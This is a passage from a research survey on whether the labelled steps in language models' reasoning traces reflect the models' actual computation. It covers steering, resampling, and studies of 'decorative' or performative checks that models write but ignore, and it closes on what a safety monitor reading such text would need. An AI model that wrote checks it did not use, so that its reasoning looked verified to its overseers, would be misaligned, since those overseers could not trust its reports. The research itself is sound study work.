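Some evidence suggests that steering can do more than promote words. In one example, the model was checking different values of a number $m$. Promoting words such as "another" only made it write "let me check m=another value", while steering with the SAE feature made it look for a different approach. But the advantage over promoting keywords was small in some cases. For reasoning from a hypothesis on AIME, the distilled Llama model scored 32% with keywords and 41% with the SAE feature.

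Fang and colleagues also chose features using the ReasonScore of Galichin and colleagues, which selects features that are active around reasoning words. Only 33% of those features could control a strategy in one model and 27% in the other, compared with 61% and 52% of the features chosen for promoting the keywords. This makes sense if the aim is control, but it also means that promoting the right words is a good predictor of successful steering.

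*Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) compared two methods that work without labels. It steered gpt-oss-20b with an activation cluster and with SAE features from the same layer. The cluster worked on 30 of 33 prompts, while the best single feature and a combination of five features each worked on 20. The paper measured success by the number of words associated with hedging, verification and considering alternatives, so the result shows that clusters can be effective for steering but not whether the model checked anything.

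### A backtracking direction that the base model doesn't use

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues found a direction whose effect depends on the model it is added to. They had GPT-4o mark backtracking sentences in 300 traces from R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They then ran the traces through the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and recorded its layer-10 activations shortly before each marked sentence, usually near the start of the previous sentence. They averaged these activations and subtracted the overall average to get a steering vector.

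The reasoning model wrote "Wait" and "Hmm" much more often when they added this vector to it, but the base model did not. They repeated the procedure with activations from the reasoning model and got a similar vector (cosine similarity of about 0.74), which also worked only in the reasoning model.

So the base model already has this direction in its activations, but only the reasoning model uses it to start backtracking. The label "backtracking" is therefore misleading. The researchers selected sentences using GPT-4o's labels, and the resulting vector has the expected effect in the reasoning model, but it must represent something else in the base model. It could represent a condition that often comes before backtracking, such as having just reached a doubtful result. Ward and colleagues considered "uncertainty", but their tests were inconclusive, and they write that they are "still not really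 sure what concept our steering vector represents".

The same caution applies to the hybrid model. o4-mini named its categories based on the reasoning model's sentences, but the vectors act on the base model. To justify the names, researchers would have to show that each vector makes the base model do more of what its name describes, for example that the verification vector makes it verify more. In the 2025 version, the main evidence is that the vectors learned to predict the reasoning model's text and that accuracy rose.

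Ward and colleagues' result also limits the claim that base models already have the ability to reason, because neither of their vectors made the base model backtrack. This doesn't contradict the hybrid model's results, since a vector trained to produce backtracking might work even if one computed as a difference of averages doesn't. But none of the nine published schemes has a separate category for backtracking, so the hybrid model's results can't show that a base model has the ability to backtrack.

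### When a vector only promotes "Wait"

Steering can change a model's reasoning even if the vector only makes "Wait" more likely, because the model often rechecks its work after writing that word. Fang and colleagues took problems that their models had answered incorrectly and added "wait" to the end of each trace to make the models continue. On MATH500, this alone led the distilled Llama model to correct 21% of its wrong answers. Adding a vector from labelled text raised this to 22%, and SAE features raised it to 33%. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 18%, 21% and 24%, with wide margins of error.

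Steering with a "Wait" vector could produce more checks, longer traces and better answers even if the sentences in the category behind it have only a word in common.

Ward and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that their layer-10 steering vector only makes the model write words like "wait" and "but". They translated the vector directly into output tokens, a method called the logit lens, and found that it didn't favour these words. Vectors from later layers did favour them but were less effective for steering. So the layer-10 vector doesn't promote the words directly, but the 22 layers after it could still turn it into a signal to write "Wait", and the researchers measured its effect mainly by counting such words.

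The researchers checked this measure by having GPT-4o label the sentences containing "wait". It labelled 63% of them as backtracking without steering, but only 48% at the highest steering strength, so the vector may have increased the use of the word more than the behaviour. GPT-4o may also have been too strict, since it sometimes labelled backtracking as uncertainty, and the researchers themselves judged about 83% of the sentences found by keyword to be real backtracking.

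Even random noise made the reasoning model write "Wait" somewhat more often, though much less than the steering vector did. An increase in reflection words is therefore weak evidence unless it is clearly larger than the increase from noise of similar strength.

Steering can show that a model's later output depends on a direction, at least at the layer and strength tested. If researchers measure something other than wording, such as which cities a route visits, it can also show that the effect goes beyond vocabulary. It can't show that the model normally relies on the direction. Ward and colleagues found that their direction was active throughout ordinary traces, including where the model didn't backtrack, and that the model sometimes backtracked when the direction was absent. Although steering with this direction is very effective at making the model write "Wait", using it to sort sentences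 into "backtracking" and "other" would mislabel many of them.

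## Whether a labelled sentence shows what the model computes

Suppose every annotator and every clustering run labelled "Dividing back, 102 / 6 = 17" as a check. The label would correctly describe the sentence's role in the text, but the model could still have copied the 17 instead of dividing. One way to test this would be to plant an error earlier in the trace. If the trace said that 17 times 6 is 112, a model that divides would get about 18.7, which could expose the error, while a model that only imitates a check might still write 17.

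Few researchers have run exactly this test. Most measure something easier, which is whether a sentence affects the model's answer.

### Resampling from a point in the trace

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan and colleagues studied 20 traces, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten questions. GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight categories: setting up the problem, planning, recalling facts, computing, managing uncertainty (which includes backtracking), consolidating results, checking, and stating the final answer. Computing was the most common category (32.7% of sentences), followed by recalling facts (20.1%).

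They first measured importance by forced answering. They stopped the trace after each sentence, made the model answer immediately, and repeated this 100 times to see how the sentence changed the distribution of answers. By this measure, computing sentences mattered most. But a calculation may be the inevitable result of an earlier plan, and forced answering misses the plan's effect because the model has to answer before carrying it out.

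Their main measure lets the model continue. It compares the final answers of 100 continuations that keep sentence $S_i$ with those of 100 in which the model writes a new sentence $T_i$ in its place:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\big\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

$A$ is the final answer with the original sentence and $A'$ is the answer with the replacement. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they diverge. The condition $T_i \not\approx S_i$ keeps only replacements whose meaning differs enough from the original, because a paraphrase would show little about whether the sentence matters.

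Planning and uncertainty sentences scored highest, and the same pattern appeared in a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It started by counting four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits, which gives the wrong answer, 20. Sentence 13 introduced a plan to convert the number to decimal first, and the share of continuations reaching the correct answer, 19, rose sharply. Forcing the model to answer right after this sentence misses the sentence's importance, because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

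*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) distinguishes the "commitment", the probability that the model is right if it has to answer now, from the "verdict", the probability that it will be right if it continues. A good plan can raise the verdict immediately and the commitment only later.

Checking sentences had low importance when measured by resampling, although they received a lot of attention from later sentences through certain attention heads. The model could still have been checking its work, because a check that confirms a correct result leaves the answer unchanged, however carefully it is done. In the binary example, the model later rechecked its decimal conversion, and blocking attention to the original result changed the confirming sentence. The confirmation therefore depended on the original result, but that would also be true if the model had merely copied the number.

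### Reflection after the first answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) counted how often reflection changes an answer. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks. A language model marked every line that contained a candidate answer, and people judged 94% of a sample of these marks to be correct. Kang and colleagues treated the text between two successive candidates as a reflection and compared the two answers.

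Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and in most cases under 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. The text after the first candidate answer used 16.8–47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4–3.5 percentage points.

The 2% figure makes reflection look worse than it is, because many reflections follow an answer that is already right. A better measure is how often a right answer follows a wrong one, which was only 3.6–5.9% of the time in smaller models that Kang and colleagues trained on reflective traces. Even this figure mixes two abilities, since a model could notice an error and still be unable to solve the problem.

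The study also leaves out checks that come before the first complete answer, and these seemed more useful in the ReasoningFlow traces of Lee and colleagues. Later reflection still has some effect. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, and accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 70.8% to 65.0%.

Their training experiment suggests that reflective text can also help a model learn without teaching it to correct its own mistakes. They fine-tuned two models on traces cut off at different points, from the first candidate answer to the sixth, and kept the total number of tokens the same. Training on the longest traces instead of the shortest raised accuracy by 4.05 points, of which 3.75 came from better first answers. Adding more traces with successful corrections didn't make the models better at correcting themselves.

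### Checks that the model ignores

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, came closer to planting an error. They changed numbers in a trace by small random amounts and measured the model's confidence in its original answer, $y^*$. Each step $s$ gets a "True-Thinking Score":

$$\text{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big|P(y^* \mid C, s) - P(y^* \mid C, s')\big| + \big|P(y^* \mid C', s) - P(y^* \mid C', s')\big|\Big)$$

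$C$ is the text before the step, $C'$ is the same text with altered numbers, and $s'$ is the altered step. The first difference shows whether the model needs the step when the earlier text is intact, and the second shows whether the step can lead the model to its answer when the earlier text is wrong.

The division check can illustrate the score with invented probabilities. If the earlier text is intact, altering the check might make no difference, so the first term is 0. If the earlier text gives a wrong product, the model might answer 102 with a probability of 70% after the intact check and 10% after an altered one, so the second term is 0.6 and the score is 0.3. A check that has no effect on the model's answer would score close to 0.

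The paper covers eleven models, some as recent as Kimi-K2.6. On MATH, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps scored 0.005 or less, as did about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Most of these "decorative" steps were calculations, but some were checks. In one check, Nemotron3-Nano verified a trigonometric identity, and altering the numbers changed the model's confidence by less than one part in a hundred billion.

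A step can score low because the model read it carefully, noticed that an altered number was wrong, and disregarded it. Better evidence that the model ignored a step comes from cases where the earlier text contained an error, the check was correct, and the model still gave the wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues built a steering vector from high-scoring and low-scoring steps and added it over such checks. At the best layer, this recovered the right answer in about 51% of cases. The wording of the check was the same before and after steering, so a text label couldn't distinguish a check the model uses from one it ignores.

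### When the answer is already settled

Research on newer models also finds that they write a lot of text after settling on an answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model to answer after every sentence of their reasoning traces. They kept only traces in which the reasoning had clearly raised the model's confidence. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. Gemma often reached it after 13–23% of the tokens and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. Hedging and rechecking remained common afterwards.

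They then altered 20% of the numbers on one side of the boundary. gpt-oss-20b kept its answer in 61% of runs when the changes came before the boundary and in 95% when they came after it. The comparison is uneven because in the first condition they removed everything after the boundary, so the model had no later text to correct the error with, while in the second the whole original derivation was still there. When they altered half of the later numbers, the answer changed in 28% of runs, so that text has some effect on the answer.

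*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) addresses the objection that such steps could be real checks that happen to pass. In 314 traces, the model's answer never changed across 1,704 steps after commitment. The paper argues that real verification would have led to at least a few revisions. The strength of this argument depends on how many of the committed answers were wrong, because a good check would leave a correct answer unchanged.

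How well a sentence reflects the model's computation also depends on the difficulty of the question. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained small classifiers, or probes, to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from their activations. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probes could often predict the answer long before a language model reading the trace could. On the harder questions of GPQA-Diamond, the probes' and the reader's predictions for DeepSeek-R1 improved at similar rates, which suggests that DeepSeek-R1 was still working out its answer as it wrote.

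Boppana and colleagues also found that backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in responses where the probes' predictions shifted a lot. This is good evidence that such sentences are somehow connected to real uncertainty. But the shifts didn't consistently occur at the same steps as the backtracking, and hard questions could cause both.

Most traces probably contain a mixture. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) found that in nearly all the models it tested, the final answer became more probable on average as the model received more of its own trace. This average can keep rising until the end of the trace even if the answer settles early in many individual traces.

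These forced-answering methods all show when an answer becomes available. *Drop the Act* (2026) calls this temporal faithfulness and distinguishes it from causal faithfulness, which requires the written steps to have caused the model's internal computation. A model could have its answer early and still do a real check, or work through a trace to the end using a method it never writes down.

### PRISM: text categories and internal regimes

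*PRISM* (Chang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) describes each reasoning step by its text and by its activations. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct assigns the text to one of four categories: setup and retrieval, analysis and computation, uncertainty and verification, or final answer. The activations come from the step's first token, at every layer. Within each text category, the paper sorts these activations using a Gaussian mixture, a form of clustering in which a point can belong partly to several clusters. It calls the clusters "regimes". A single step can pass through several regimes between the first layer and the last.

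A further set of probabilities connects one step to the next:

$$J^{(c,c')}_{j,k} = P\big(c_t = c',\; z_{t,1} = k \;\big|\; c_{t-1} = c,\; z_{t-1,L} = j\big)$$

Here $c_t$ is the text category of step $t$, and $z_{t,\ell}$ is its regime at layer $\ell$ of $L$. $J$ is the probability that the next step has category $c'$ and starts in regime $k$, given that the previous step had category $c$ and ended in regime $j$. Summing $J$ over $k$ shows how well the previous step's internal state predicts the next text category.

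The two descriptions partly agree. In Bespoke-Stratos-7B on GPQA-Diamond, verification steps were well separated from the other three categories along the two main directions of variation. Regimes also helped predict the next step. A setup step was followed by another setup step 80% of the time when it ended in one regime, but 35% of the time when it ended in another. However, an appendix table has only zeros for two of the six setup regimes, so some of these percentages may be based on very few steps.

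The labels and the model's activations diverge in several places. Setup, computation and final-answer steps have different labels but were close together along the same two directions. Verification steps have the same label in correct and incorrect traces, but at the last layer one regime was about 24 percentage points more common in incorrect traces. Prompts can also change the labels and activations by different amounts. The chance that one computation step followed another fell from 63.6% to 54.9% when the model was asked to be concise, and to 53.6% when it was asked to explore several paths. The second prompt changed the internal profile of computation steps two and a half times as much as the first.

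In the text alone, incorrect traces seemed to get stuck in verification. Across four small models, a verification step led back to computation 34.2% of the time in correct traces and 28.3% in incorrect ones. The model might be rechecking without doing new work, or it might be facing a harder problem.

PRISM shows that steps with the same label can have different internal states, but it doesn't identify the computation behind them. The regimes may partly reflect how a step begins, since its first token is often a word like "Wait" or "So". Because Chang and colleagues fitted the regimes separately for each of the four labels, they couldn't have found an internal category that spans more than one label.

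Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Does It Think?*, start from clusters of activations. They measure how much the pattern of similarities between a step's tokens changes from each layer to the next, and add up these changes to get the step's "energy". Final steps had the lowest energy in Phi-4-mini but often the highest in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. The published examples use different tasks for each model, which could explain some of this difference. Incorrect traces tended to have lower energy at final verification, which would fit a less thorough check, but Wei and colleagues stress that this is only a correlation.

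### What follows for text labels and for clusters

Whether people define the categories in advance or have a language model propose them, agreement between annotators shows that a label describes the text reliably, not that the model used the step. A count of "verification" includes every written check, so an increase after training could come from more checks that the model ignores. This doesn't undermine Gandhi and colleagues' finding that written behaviours help a model learn, but Kang and colleagues' results suggest that the benefit needn't come from catching errors.

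Clusters of activations may also fail to show what the model computes. To write a sentence that checks its work, a model has to represent that it is writing a check, and a cluster could reflect this even if the answer comes from somewhere else. Jeong and colleagues found that their directions for reasoning operations worked almost as well on steps that contained factual errors (an AUC of 0.955) as on comparable steps without them (0.971). So the activations encoded the kind of step largely regardless of whether the model carried it out correctly. Blocking attention to the 30 tokens before a step also weakened the signal at its first token, as we would expect if the model represents the step's role in the text. Jeong and colleagues describe their labels as approximate labels of functions expressed in text, not of hidden cognitive states.

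Activations have an advantage here because they can contain information that the text lacks. Scalena and colleagues trained probes to tell whether the model had no answer yet, a temporary one or its final one, and Zhao and colleagues found a direction that affects whether a model uses a step. Researchers could use these measures to divide a category like "Verifying Intermediate Results" into checks made before and after the answer is settled, or into checks that the model uses and checks that it doesn't. The published schemes don't make either distinction, because Venhoff and colleagues selected them for how well their descriptions fit the sentences.

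### When the role in the text is enough

People who study the text can reply that a step's role is worth knowing in itself. A line in a published proof can serve as a check even if the mathematician didn't need it to find the result. A model's trace is also part of its input as it continues, so what it has written can affect what it does next, as the resampling experiments show for plans.

A sentence's labelled role is enough for several purposes. Someone comparing two versions of a model can report that one writes fewer checks. Someone looking for the error in a trace needs to know which step is supposed to support which. A developer choosing training examples can select for written behaviours and measure whether accuracy improves. Kang and colleagues used early stopping to cut Qwen3-8B's tokens by 24.5%, which lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. They did this without knowing whether any of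 the reflections were real checks.

The role of a sentence such as "Let me double-check" is not enough to show that a model has tested a risky conclusion. A safety monitor that relies on the sentence also needs evidence that the model would have changed the conclusion if the check had failed.
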